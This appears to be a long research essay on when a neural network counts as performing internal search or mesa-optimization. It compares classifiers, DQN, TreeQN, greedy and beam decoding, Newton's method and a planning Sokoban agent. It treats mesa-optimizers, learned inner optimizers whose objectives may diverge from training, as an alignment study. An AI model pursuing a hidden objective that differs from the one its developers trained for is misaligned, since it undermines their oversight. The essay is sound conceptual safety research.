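An evaluator that works from independent descriptions of candidates should be able to score new candidates. A chess program can score a position that has never occurred in any game. The small classifier can't score "badger", because it has no row for badgers and nothing in the network turns the word into one. Requiring an evaluator that can score unfamiliar candidates would exclude ordinary classifiers and Atari networks with a fixed output for each action.

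This view has some merit. If we know that an evaluator can handle new candidates, we have some idea of what the system will do when it gets a new option, which is the kind of prediction Hubinger wanted.

CLIP meets this requirement, and so does the version of the small classifier that picks the most catlike of several pictures, even if none of them appeared in training. A route planner that looks up the travel times of three known routes in a table fails it.

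TreeQN, the game-playing network that Hubinger and colleagues gave as an example of an optimizer, is also a hard case. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, gave it a separate set of weights for predicting the effect of each action, so it can't score an action it was built without. But it can score sequences of actions that never came up in training. With six actions, for example, six sets of weights are enough to score all 36 sequences of two. TreeQN therefore passes if its candidates are sequences and fails if they are single actions, and it outputs a single action.

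### An objective separate from the choice

The 2019 definition requires an explicit objective, which we could take to mean that a system must keep its criterion separate from the mechanism that chooses. The classifier meets this requirement because we can change either its weights or its argmax without changing the other. For example, if we replace argmax with an operation that returns the lowest-scoring option, the same three logits produce "fox".

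A stricter version would require the scores to mean something apart from their role in the choice. In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, a reader remarked that a trained deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of network Mnih and colleagues built, behaves as if it optimizes the game's score, although it does no search while playing. One of the paper's authors was less sure, because a DQN takes an argmax over its estimates of future score. The author called this rudimentary optimisation and said that if training goes well, the estimates literally represent the agent's objective. The author contrasted DQNs with policy networks, which are trained to choose well but whose outputs don't have to represent an objective. The author admitted to being quite confused about DQNs and didn't mention classifiers, but a DQN's last layer has the same form as a classifier's.

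If we add 5 to every output of a DQN, it chooses the same action, but its estimates are now wrong by 5 points. Adding 5 to every logit of a policy network introduces no error, because only the differences between the logits matter. Classifiers are like DQNs in that they produce estimates. Softmax turns their logits into estimated probabilities that each label is correct, and these can be accurate or inaccurate whatever the program does with them. For example, if a network gives "chicken" a probability of 0.7 for each of 1,000 pictures, about 700 of them should show chickens.

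This version also separates systems that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues made a second agent, ATreeC, by adding a softmax layer to TreeQN and training the result as a policy network. ATreeC's outputs are not trained to estimate future score, as TreeQN's are, but they come from the same kind of tree, so it would be odd to say that only TreeQN searches.

We could go further and require a system to keep what it values separate from what it knows. A chess program stores the rules of chess separately from the value of a queen, so a programmer could change the objective without changing the rules. The classifier fails this test because its fox weights reflect what foxes look like, while the aim of labelling pictures correctly appears only in the loss that training reduced. A DQN also fails, because its estimates combine how the game works with what the game rewards. If the designers changed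 the number of points for catching a fish, every estimate that depended on catching fish would be out of date. A system that separates its values from its knowledge needs some way to represent what its actions would do.

### Two ways to value an action

This suggests requiring a system to score each candidate by predicting its consequences. DQN and TreeQN both choose the action with the highest value, but only TreeQN is built to look ahead.

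In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions one after another and receives rewards, such as points in a game. The value of an action, $Q(s, a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less in this total, because each step into the future multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

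*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the code for a typical Atari DQN. The earlier layers turn four screen images into 512 features, and the last layer computes one number per action. The program picks the action with the largest number, except when it picks at random to explore. Without the exploration, this is an argmax classifier whose classes are the actions.

Imagine a submarine game with two actions, dive and surface, and suppose that the earlier layers reduce the screen to the features (2, 1). A DQN with the weights (2, 1) for dive and (1, 4) for surface computes

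$$Q(\text{dive}) = 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5, \qquad Q(\text{surface}) = 1 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 6,$$

so the submarine surfaces.

TreeQN treats the features as an internal state, $z$, and applies three learned functions to it. One predicts the state that each action would lead to, one predicts the reward, and one gives a value to any state. The network uses them to build a tree of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. For sequences of two actions, a simplified version of its formula is

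$$Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[\, r(z_a, a') + \gamma V(z_{aa'}) \,\big],$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $V$ is the value of a state, $z_a$ is the predicted state after action $a$, and $z_{aa'}$ is the predicted state after both actions.

Let the three functions be very simple. From a state $(x, y)$, diving leads to $(0, y)$ and earns $2x$ points, while surfacing leads to $(2y, x)$ and earns nothing. The value of a state is $4x + 2y$, and the discount factor is 0.5. (The numbers in a state needn't stand for anything as readable as oxygen or depth.)

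| First action | State after it | Second action | State after both | Value from the second action on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dive, earns 4 | (0, 1) | dive | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| dive, earns 4 | (0, 1) | surface | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| surface, earns 0 | (2, 2) | dive | (0, 2) | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |
| surface, earns 0 | (2, 2) | surface | (4, 2) | 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 |

The best continuation after diving is worth 4, so diving is worth 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The best continuation after surfacing is worth 10, so surfacing is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. This time the submarine dives. (The real TreeQN replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours larger values, which would give 3.86 instead of 4 for the continuation after diving. The average allows training to adjust every branch instead of only the best one.)

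Both programs end by comparing two numbers, 5 and 6 in the DQN and 6 and 5 in TreeQN, and outputting the action with the larger one. They differ only in how they compute the numbers.

A DQN's scores are predictions too. Its 6 estimates the discounted points that will follow if the submarine surfaces. We could similarly say that a classifier predicts how likely each answer is to be marked correct, so if any prediction were enough, classifiers would again count as internal search. The requirement has to be that the system computes an outcome for each candidate, such as the state (2, 2), and then scores the candidate by scoring that outcome. An ordinary classifier doesn't do this, since nothing in it represents what would happen after it outputs "cat".

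We can't tell whether a network meets this requirement by inspecting its output layer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a DQN with a sufficiently expressive network might learn an algorithm like TreeQN's, with the tree somewhere in its earlier layers. The requirement therefore doesn't exclude every network with the same kind of output layer as the tiny DQN in the example, though it does exclude that DQN.

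### Looking ahead in advance

The DQN's numbers have to come from somewhere. During training, the agent takes an action, receives a reward $r$ and sees the next screen, $s'$. Gradient descent then moves the network's estimate for that action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Suppose the submarine surfaces, earns nothing and reaches a screen where the best action has an estimated value of 12. The target is then 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6. This is the same arithmetic as at the top of TreeQN's tree, except that the game supplied the next state. Mnih and colleagues call their method model-free because it never estimates how the game works.

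Action values effectively cache the results of one-step searches. An agent that has only state values needs a model of the game to look one step ahead and find its best action, but an agent that has action values can pick the action with the highest value without knowing what its actions do. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, emphasizes how much planning and learning methods share. Only planning methods require a model, but both look ahead to future events, compute a value from them and use it to update an estimate.

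Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a more general distinction between direct and amortised optimizers. A direct optimizer works out a solution to each problem separately, as a chess program does when it builds a new tree for each move. An amortised optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions, then applies it to each new problem in one step that takes little computation. Most of the computation goes into the learning, which is reused for every later problem. Millidge counts Q-learning and essentially all supervised learning, including classifier training, as amortised. On this account, an argmax classifier and a tree search are different kinds of optimizer even though both end by picking the highest score.

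The distinction also partly restores the link between search and danger. According to Millidge, a direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily different from its past behaviour. An amortised optimizer's behaviour in a new situation depends on how well its mapping generalises from the training data, and more computing power would only make it better at modelling the solutions in that data. One commenter disputed the safety conclusion, replying that any task can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so describing a system that way doesn't make it more benign.

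In these terms, mesa-optimization happens when training an amortised optimizer produces a direct optimizer inside it. A softmax layer at the end of a network is not evidence that this has happened.

Stating the distinction as a formula is harder. Another commenter on Millidge's post suggested that direct optimization means picking the action with the lowest loss. But minimizing a loss is equivalent to maximizing a score, so this is the generate-and-evaluate definition again, and the cat, dog and fox classifier still fits it. The commenter's definition leaves out how the system computes the loss, which was the only difference between the DQN and TreeQN.

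### Whether caching is a matter of degree

A critic can reply that working out a score and recalling one are not sharply distinct. Most programs that look ahead stop at some point and use a stored estimate for everything beyond it. AlphaGo combined tree search with such learned estimates. TreeQN with two steps uses a stored function to value the four states at the ends of its branches.

The submarine example makes the point more sharply. If we cut the tree to one step, diving leads to (0, 1), which has a value of 2, and surfacing leads to (2, 2), which has a value of 12. Diving is then worth 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and surfacing 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6, exactly as in the DQN. This isn't a coincidence. For any state $(x, y)$, the one-step tree computes

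$$Q(\text{dive}) = 2x + 0.5\,(4 \times 0 + 2y) = 2x + y,$$

$$Q(\text{surface}) = 0 + 0.5\,(4 \times 2y + 2x) = x + 4y.$$

These are the DQN's two rows of weights, (2, 1) and (1, 4). If we multiply out the predictions beforehand, the predicted states disappear and an ordinary last layer remains. The two programs agree on every screen, just as the softmax and sigmoid versions of the cat-and-dog classifier agree on every picture. TreeQN's real functions aren't linear, so they don't multiply out this neatly, but a large enough ordinary network could approximate the result.

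Farquhar and colleagues write that TreeQN can also be viewed as a model-free method, a DQN in which a network that reuses its weights at every branch replaces some of the layers. They describe a spectrum from this to ordinary planning with a perfect model, and they tried to move along it by penalizing wrong predictions of rewards and states during training. In the game Seaquest, a moderate penalty on reward predictions helped, but the penalty on state predictions didn't. They left the state penalty out of the later experiments, so nothing in the training directly pushed the predicted states to match the states that followed. The agents also frequently didn't go on to take the actions on the branches that the tree had scored most highly.

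TreeQN nevertheless played better on average than the paper's DQN in eight of nine Atari games. In Seaquest, it scored 9,302 points with a one-step tree and 8,241 with a two-step tree, compared with 3,465 for the DQN. The two-step tree did better than the one-step tree in six of the nine games, usually by a small margin, though deeper trees had a clearer advantage in a box-pushing puzzle. So on Atari, much of the benefit probably came from splitting each action's value into a reward and the value of a next state, which a one-step tree already does.

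These results make it hard to say what should count as a predicted outcome. If a predicted state doesn't have to match anything, then nearly any network that computes a separate hidden vector for each action has predicted states. If it does, TreeQN may not have them, although Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimizer by design.

Some methods are designed to mix the two approaches. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues treat policy networks as amortised optimizers and observe that mapping situations directly to actions can give poor results. They instead use a learned network that improves its choice over several steps while the agent runs. People seem to mix the approaches too. Millidge cites cognitive science research suggesting that people rely almost entirely on cached responses for familiar tasks but can plan when a task is new and they have the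 energy.

Image classifiers are still far from the blurred boundary between TreeQN and a DQN, because they don't compute outcomes for their labels, even inaccurate ones. We could use algebra to rewrite a classifier's last layer as a one-step tree with invented next states, but like the thermostat's scores, those states would exist only in our description.

Multiplying out the predictions also gets much harder as the tree grows. In the two-step tree, the best second action depends on the state, so no single row of weights per action gives the right values everywhere. With 18 actions and ten steps, there are about 3.6 trillion sequences. A program that tried them all would be slow, but it would need to store only how each action changes the state, plus the reward and value functions. An exact cached version might need to store a vast number of separate cases. A realistic DQN would have to approximate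 them, and the approximations might fail in unfamiliar situations where the tree still worked.

Another reply is that systems differ in whether they can use more time. Extending the tree from one step to two changed the submarine's choice from surface to dive, although the three learned functions stayed the same. The DQN in the example has nothing to extend, and running it again gives 5 and 6 again. Ordinary classifiers can't use extra time either, but a chess program can use it to look further ahead. It isn't clear that TreeQN could do the same, because Farquhar and colleagues say only that its learned functions are useful for planning that works the same way as in training.

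### From search to planning

Requiring predicted outcomes correctly classifies some cases that the construction requirement got wrong. The wedding guest now counts as searching, because they imagine how the train journey and the drive would each go, and it doesn't matter who suggested the two plans. The program that looks one turn ahead on a Rubik's Cube counts too, since it works out the position each turn would produce and then scores it.

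But requiring a search to predict outcomes also excludes many other searches. When the Viterbi algorithm tags "dogs" as a noun, it doesn't predict what will happen as a result. A person with ten keys tries each one in the lock instead of predicting whether it will turn. A comment on Millidge's post gives a more modern example. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that scores answers. A program can have the language model write many answers, score them all with the reward model and return the best one. This program clearly generates and evaluates candidates. Its evaluator is learned, is separate from the model that writes the answers, and can score answers nobody has written before. But the evaluator scores the text itself and doesn't need to predict what would happen if someone read it.

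The requirement even excludes gradient descent, which reduces the loss without simulating what the resulting network would do in the world. If we stretch the word "consequence" so that a low loss is a consequence of choosing certain weights, then being marked correct is also a consequence of answering "cat", and the requirement no longer excludes classifiers.

A similar disagreement came up in an online discussion of mesa-optimization. One participant called a program more search-like if it enumerates possible actions and evaluates their consequences. Another objected that this describes only brute-force search, and that gradient descent is a search method even though almost none of its work is directly evaluating the consequences of actions.

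The requirement is really a definition of planning, so learning algorithms would no longer count as optimizers. That might be acceptable for the purposes of Hubinger and colleagues, because their example of a neural network that could be an optimizer is one that predicts the outcomes of plans and looks for a plan with a desired result. A system that represents the results of its actions also seems more likely to try to push the world in some direction than one that picks labels.

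Whether a system meets this requirement doesn't determine whether it is worrying. A thermostat could meet it by predicting that a room will be at 19 degrees with the heating on and 16 with it off, and choosing whichever setting gets closer to 20. A DQN that predicts no future states fails it, but can still act as if it wanted a high score in any situation where its cached values are accurate.

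## Requiring iteration

The requirements so far restrict the candidates or the evaluator. We could instead require a search to make more than one attempt. An ordinary classifier scores each label once and picks one, with nothing like the repeated refinement that NicholasKees and janus describe.

Iteration can make a search much more powerful. Suppose a lock has a 20-digit code and a display that shows how many digits of each guess are right. The best of 1,000 random guesses will typically have seven right digits. Someone who starts from one guess, changes a digit at a time and keeps the changes that raise the count will find the code within 181 guesses, out of $10^{20}$ possible codes. People who worry about systems that find extreme options could reasonably reserve the word "search" for procedures that can find them.

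### Selection and control

The best-known account of search as repeated attempts is Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues. Demski argued that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process repeatedly constructs and evaluates options, finding better ones over many rounds, and eventually outputs one. The standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a solution and keeps the improvements, along with some changes for the worse early on.

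A selection process can typically construct any option in its search space and gets direct feedback on each one. An option's quality doesn't depend on which options the process tried before, and only the final output matters.

A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't fly several routes and then choose the best. Each adjustment affects where it can go next, and it can't go back. Demski also counts thermostats as control processes, along with plants, which achieve complicated things without any apparent target stored inside them. A chess program uses both control and selection. Its moves in a real game are final, so playing the game is control, but it picks each move by selection, trying out many moves in its search tree.

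Demski pointed out that the 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and thought this wasn't obviously the right choice. One of the 2019 paper's authors replied that selectors seem to behave more coherently on new inputs. Given a very different input, a selector will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in this argument.

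### A classifier as one round of selection

Two cases in *Selection vs Control* look a lot like an argmax classifier. One is the "filter", which accepts some options and rejects others. Demski calls it the most basic example of selection, but says its ability to optimize is limited because it allows only one round.

The other is a limiting case. If evaluating an option is infinitely expensive, a system can't test anything and has to produce a good option at the first attempt, which is pure control. At the opposite extreme, evaluation is so cheap that the system can check every option and output the maximum. (Demski didn't think the cost of evaluation captured the whole distinction, partly because gradient descent works with imperfect feedback and is still selection.)

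The cat, dog and fox classifier is at the low-compute extreme. It scores all three labels and outputs the best, so we can also see it as a filter that lets a single label through. It has the other typical features of selection. It can score any label on its list, the fox logit is 0 whether or not the network has already computed the cat logit, and nothing depends on the losing labels once the program has its answer. The classifier makes no second attempt, but it has no labels left to try after scoring all three.

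Demski doesn't discuss classifiers, but on this account they are a weak form of selection. Anyone who wants to exclude them has to treat the second attempt as a requirement, not just a typical feature.

### Repetition and feedback

"Trying again" can mean repetition, where the system performs the same steps again, or feedback, where earlier scores change what it tries next. In the lock example, making 1,000 random guesses is repetition without feedback, while changing one digit at a time uses both.

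Repetition alone is too weak a requirement, because even a simple argmax program loops through the labels. A classifier run on every frame of a 25-frame-per-second video generates, evaluates and selects 25 times a second, but each frame gets the same label it would have got on its own.

Feedback also needs a careful definition. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels finds the highest logit by a knockout tournament, with ten rounds of comparing labels in pairs and keeping the winners. The results of each round determine which labels it compares next, but the network computed all 1,000 logits before the tournament began. We can exclude the tournament by requiring earlier scores to affect which candidates the system *scores* next, not just which ones it compares.

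A definition that mentions iteration can easily miss this. *Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) compares several search algorithms and uses the comparison to define search as a process that generates initial sets of options, repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and ends by choosing a single action. Each round can include comparing options and eliminating some of them. If we treat labels as actions, the tournament seems to qualify. Hudson doesn't mention classifiers but calls the definition useless because it is far too broad to help identify search in a network.

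### Greedy search and beam search

Language models repeat an argmax in greedy decoding. A program picks the model's most probable next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes explain that this takes one forward pass per token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 rounds of argmax. Hugging Face's guide *How to generate text* (2020) calls the procedure "greedy search".

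A commenter on Hudson's post went further and described next-token prediction as a kind of search, since the model evaluates all the tokens and chooses the most probable. This is the central step of the triviality objection, though the commenter didn't mean it as an objection. A reply took no position on whether language models search internally, but said that the relevant output is the whole probability distribution, not the chosen token, and that producing one distribution doesn't require search. If that is right, choosing 500 tokens in a row is no better evidence of search inside the network than choosing one.

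Greedy decoding has a kind of feedback, because each chosen token becomes part of the input and changes later scores. In Demski's terms, this is closer to control, because the program follows one path, never goes back, and makes choices that affect how good later choices are. Hugging Face gives an example in which this leads to a worse result. The text so far is "The", and the table shows two possible next words, each with a word that could follow.

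| Next word | Probability | Word after that | Probability | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.5 | woman | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| dog | 0.4 | has | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Greedy decoding picks "nice" and produces "The nice woman", which has a probability of 0.20. It misses "The dog has", which has a probability of 0.36, because "dog" was the second most likely word after "The". Beam search that keeps two partial texts extends both "The nice" and "The dog" and finds that "The dog has" is more probable. It can still miss the most probable text if the beginning of that text ranks third.

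Requiring repetition can't separate greedy decoding from beam search, since both repeat. Whether requiring feedback can separate them depends on whether we count tokens or texts as the candidates. Greedy decoding fails that requirement if the candidates are tokens, because it scores the same list every time, but passes if they are texts, since it scores "The nice woman" only because "nice" won the previous round. Greedy decoding is also beam search that keeps one text, which is a good reason for engineers to call it a search.

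Unlike greedy decoding, beam search can let a later score overturn an earlier preference. To do so, it has to keep at least two alternatives open for more than one round. If we required this of search, some well-known optimization methods would not qualify.

### Newton's method

Newton's method looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly moving a single point. If $f'(x)$ is the slope of the function at $x$ and $f''(x)$ is the rate at which the slope changes, the next point is

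$$x_{\text{next}} = x - \frac{f'(x)}{f''(x)}.$$

The method assumes that the slope will keep changing at its current rate and jumps to the point where the slope would reach zero. Take the function $f(x) = x^3/3 - 2x$ for positive $x$. Its slope is $x^2 - 2$, which changes at a rate of $2x$. Starting from 1, three rounds give the following.

| Point | Slope | Rate of change of slope | Next point |
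|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.41667 |
| 1.41667 | 0.00694 | 2.83333 | 1.41422 |

The points approach the square root of 2, where the slope is zero. Each slope helps determine the next point, so the method has feedback. But it never compares two points or computes $f(x)$, the quantity it is minimising, so it has nothing that corresponds to the select step.

If we add feedback to the three steps of the generate-and-evaluate definition, Newton's method isn't search, but neither is gradient descent, because it also moves a single point by using slopes. Yet Hudson lists gradient descent as a search method that starts with one option and keeps modifying it, and Hubinger and colleagues use gradient descent as their main example of an optimizer.

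If we accept both methods because they have feedback, whether or not they select, then a program that calculates the square root of 2 is searching, and a network that learned to calculate square roots this way would have internal search. In an online discussion of whether transformers run gradient descent internally, one participant said it isn't so important if a model contains something that optimizes a function like $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which is lowest where $x$ is a square root of 2. The participant thought the danger comes from objectives that concern consequences. Checking for feedback doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of objective.

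The number of rounds also depends on the problem. For $f(x) = (x - 3)^2$, the slope changes at a constant rate, so Newton's method reaches the lowest point in one step from anywhere. From 10, where the slope is 14 and its rate of change is 2, the method goes to 10 − 14/2 = 3. It would be odd if the same program searched when given a function that takes several rounds but not when given this one.

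A commenter on *Selection vs Control* gave a similar example, a program that finds the lowest point of a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero. The commenter concluded that not all optimizers are iterative. Conversely, Gauss-Jordan elimination solves systems of linear equations in many rounds without generating candidate solutions.

### Ten optimizations before one choice

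Some image classifiers iterate before their final argmax. In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, a reader praised a paper that replaces a normal classifier with "a mesa-optimizing one". The reader expected future machine learning systems to approach 100% mesa-optimizers. The details in the exchange match the handwritten-digit classifier in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018).

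Their system has a separate model for each of the ten digits. The model for sevens turns a short list of numbers, $z$, into a picture of a seven, and different lists give differently drawn sevens. To score a new picture $x$ as a seven, the program looks for the list that gives the closest match, with a penalty for unusual lists:

$$\text{score}_7(x) = \max_z \big[\,\text{match}(x, \text{seven drawn from } z) - \text{penalty}(z)\,\big].$$

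For each digit, the classifier tries 8,000 random lists, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent, so a single picture requires 80,000 random lists and 500 gradient steps. A slightly modified softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest score.

The random lists are a filter in Demski's sense, and the gradient steps are iteration with feedback. The last operation is an ordinary argmax over ten labels.

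Another commenter declined to call this mesa-optimization because a mesa-optimizer would run only once on a given input, whereas this system runs ten optimizations to classify one digit. The commenter also thought the ten objectives were the wrong kind. Training is supposed to produce correct labels, but the objective for sevens rewards explaining every picture as a seven, even a picture of a two. The commenter expected mesa-optimization to become common but didn't consider this paper evidence for that.

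Neither reason seems decisive. Finding the best list for each digit and then the best digit gives the same answer as finding the best combination of digit and list, so we could say that the system runs one optimization over combinations, with the single objective of explaining the picture. It classifies 99.0% of test pictures correctly, so this objective agrees well with the aim of training. Even a mismatch wouldn't rule out mesa-optimization, since a mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective.

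Schott and colleagues wrote the optimization loop themselves, so training didn't discover it. The commenter didn't raise this point, but it would be a good reason not to treat the system as evidence of what training tends to produce. It is a weaker reason to deny that the system is an optimizer, since TreeQN's designers also built in its tree.

Where the feedback occurs matters more for the question of iteration. A poor score for one list affects which list the program tries next, but a poor score for "seven" doesn't affect whether it scores "two". If the candidates are labels, the system goes through them once, like any other classifier, and all the iteration is inside the evaluator.

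We could remove the iteration without changing the rest of the system. During training, each digit's model has a companion network that estimates a suitable list in one pass. Schott and colleagues use gradient descent instead when classifying new pictures, because the companion network is vulnerable to adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause mistakes. In Millidge's terms, they replaced an amortised optimizer with a direct one. If the program used the companion networks instead, it would compute ten scores without any iteration and take the argmax.

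The system behaves differently from an ordinary network, which gets 99.1% of unaltered pictures right. Schott and colleagues tried many attacks on each picture and recorded the shortest distance they had to move it before the label became wrong. The median distance was 2.3 for their system and 1.1 for the ordinary network. They also started from random noise and adjusted it to make the probability each network gave for "one" as high as possible. The ordinary network gave unrecognisable pictures a probability of more than 90%, and the new system didn't. Comparing the two can't show how much the iteration helped, because the system also has a model of what each digit looks like.

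The noise pictures are relevant to the argument that selectors behave more coherently on new inputs. The ordinary network still outputs its highest-scoring label for an unrecognisable picture, as the argument implies. But its scores no longer reflect what the picture shows, so knowing that it selects by them is little help. Another drawback of Schott and colleagues' system is that it doesn't scale well. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it reached only 54% accuracy.

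### Searches that need only one round

Requiring feedback excludes ordinary classifiers, but it also excludes every exhaustive search. For example, the program that checks all 5,832 sequences of three turns on a Rubik's Cube uses no feedback, because no score affects which sequence it scores next. Whether it repeats steps can depend on the hardware, because it can score the sequences one after another on a single processor or all at once on 5,832 processors, and it gives the same answer either way.

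TreeQN fails for the same reason. It scores every branch up to a fixed length, however good or bad the other branches look. The wedding guest who imagines the train journey and the drive once each also fails, as does the person who tries all ten keys and keeps the best.

Some researchers who look for search inside networks don't require the search to take more than one round. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. A program that scored all its plans in one parallel step would meet this definition.

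Requiring feedback would still include many powerful searches, because trying everything is often practical only for small problems, as the 20-digit code shows. But it would exclude the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best of $10^{20}$ labelings without feedback, because none of its results changes which calculation comes next.

Demski suggests that feedback is so useful when a search can't try everything because deciding which option to evaluate next is itself a control problem. Each evaluation uses computing time that the algorithm can't get back. A clever search therefore contains something like a controller. If we require feedback, we require this controller as well as selection, and a brute-force search doesn't need one.

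### How many rounds fit in a forward pass

Feedback also takes time, because a system can't choose its next candidate until it has scored the previous one. This is a problem for transformers, the networks behind most language models. In one forward pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers and never returns to an earlier one. NicholasKees and janus point out that this puts a hard cap on how many steps a transformer can perform in sequence. The layers don't normally share weights either, so if a search needed to use its evaluator five times in a row, training would have to produce five copies of it in different layers.

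Even with a cap, a network can run a few rounds. For example, three blocks of layers could each perform one round of Newton's method and, starting from 1, get within about 0.000002 of the square root of 2. A fourth round would need another block. Hudson concludes that a network can only approximate a search of unlimited length, using a series of heuristics, and suggests looking for the individual steps of a search instead of the whole search.

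A few rounds of iteration may not make a program much more search-like. In another online discussion, one participant wouldn't call a program very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then acted. The participant reasoned that most of the optimization would come from whatever had set the starting point.

However, a layer can do many calculations at once, so a transformer seems better suited to scoring a modest number of candidates in parallel than to making a long series of attempts. (NicholasKees and janus think limits on computation and memory also rule out many algorithms that enumerate large numbers of states.) Requiring feedback might therefore exclude the kind of search a transformer could most easily perform in one pass.

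A network can get more rounds by reusing the same layers. A language model does this whenever it writes a token, because the next forward pass can read what earlier passes wrote. The commenter on Hudson's post noted that one can ask a model to list ten options, rate them and then choose the best. Some game-playing networks also pass their internal state back to themselves. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* reports that one such agent, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, benefits from extra computation.

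An ordinary deep classifier might already count as iterating, since each layer builds on the last. NicholasKees and janus mention evidence from the logit lens, a technique that applies a language model's output layer to the results of earlier layers. Transformers seem to find candidate answers early and refine them in later layers. The same technique could produce a score for "cat" after every layer of an image classifier, but the classifier itself calculates that score only at its last layer. Like the thermostat's scores, the earlier scores come from whoever is describing the system.

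Requiring feedback excludes ordinary classifiers, provided that the feedback must affect which candidates the system scores. Feedback is important because it lets a system use what it learns from one attempt to make a better one. But the requirement is too strict as part of a definition of search, because it excludes TreeQN and a person weighing two plans. It also does little to identify goals, since a method for calculating square roots meets it. It works better for distinguishing weak selection from stronger kinds. A classifier with three labels would then count as selecting, but only weakly, because it checks a short list once.

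## What experiments on trained networks test instead

Some researchers claim that certain trained networks plan, and their evidence comes from the layers before the output layer. They look there for traces of moves the network hasn't made yet, then test whether those traces affect what it does. They don't base the claim on the output layer, where a game-playing network scores every possible move so that a program can pick one. The triviality objection applies to that step just as it does to labelling pictures.

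### An agent that pushes boxes

In the computer puzzle Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a network that had learned a box-pushing game by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how boxes move. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each of the grid's 64 squares, and the network carries them over from one move to the next. A final part turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each of the four directions. If a program plays the direction with the highest score, the last step is an argmax classifier with four classes.

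Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence how it acts.

The second condition requires predicted outcomes, which separate TreeQN from a simple DQN. The cat, dog and fox classifier fails this condition, and it also fails the first because it represents no sequence of actions. The conditions don't clearly require an agent to compare plans, so an agent that drafts one plan, detects a fault and repairs it might meet all three. The wording in an appendix to the paper is stricter and requires the agent to arrive at its plan by evaluating different possible plans.

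### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network forms plans by training linear probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. Each probe predicts either the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square or the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The right answer can only be known from the rest of the game, so the researchers recorded 3,000 games to train the probes and 1,000 games on other levels to test them.

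If $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that a layer keeps for a square, the probe computes $w_k \cdot g$ for each answer $k$ and picks the largest. The probe is therefore an argmax classifier itself, with five classes and 160 weights, yet nobody would say that it plans. Its small size is an advantage because it can hardly work out a route by itself.

The agent never visits most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which scores each answer separately and averages the scores. If "never" were right for 90 squares out of 100, a probe that always gave that answer would have 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.19.

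As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square, such as a wall or a box. The probes trained on the network's internal numbers scored far higher. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to each probe's input improved the baseline considerably but made little difference to the probes trained on the internal numbers, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for each square at that square.

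When drawn as arrows on the board, the answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. This is good evidence that the network represents its future moves, but it could hold this information without using it to choose those moves.

### Changing the plan

The next experiment tested the third condition. To make the network represent answer $k$ at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector $w_k$ to the numbers the network keeps there. The small classifier shows why this should raise the score for $k$. Adding the fox weights (1, −2) to the features (2, 1) gives (3, −1), which raises the fox logit from 0 to 5 and changes the label to "fox". In Sokoban, the probe is not part of the agent, so the addition changes the probe's scores but changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent uses the same information.

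The researchers designed 50 levels with a short and a long route, 25 in which the agent walked the route and 25 in which it pushed a box along it. Rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels of each type. Normally the agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on that route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

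| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| longer walk, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| longer walk, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| longer push, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
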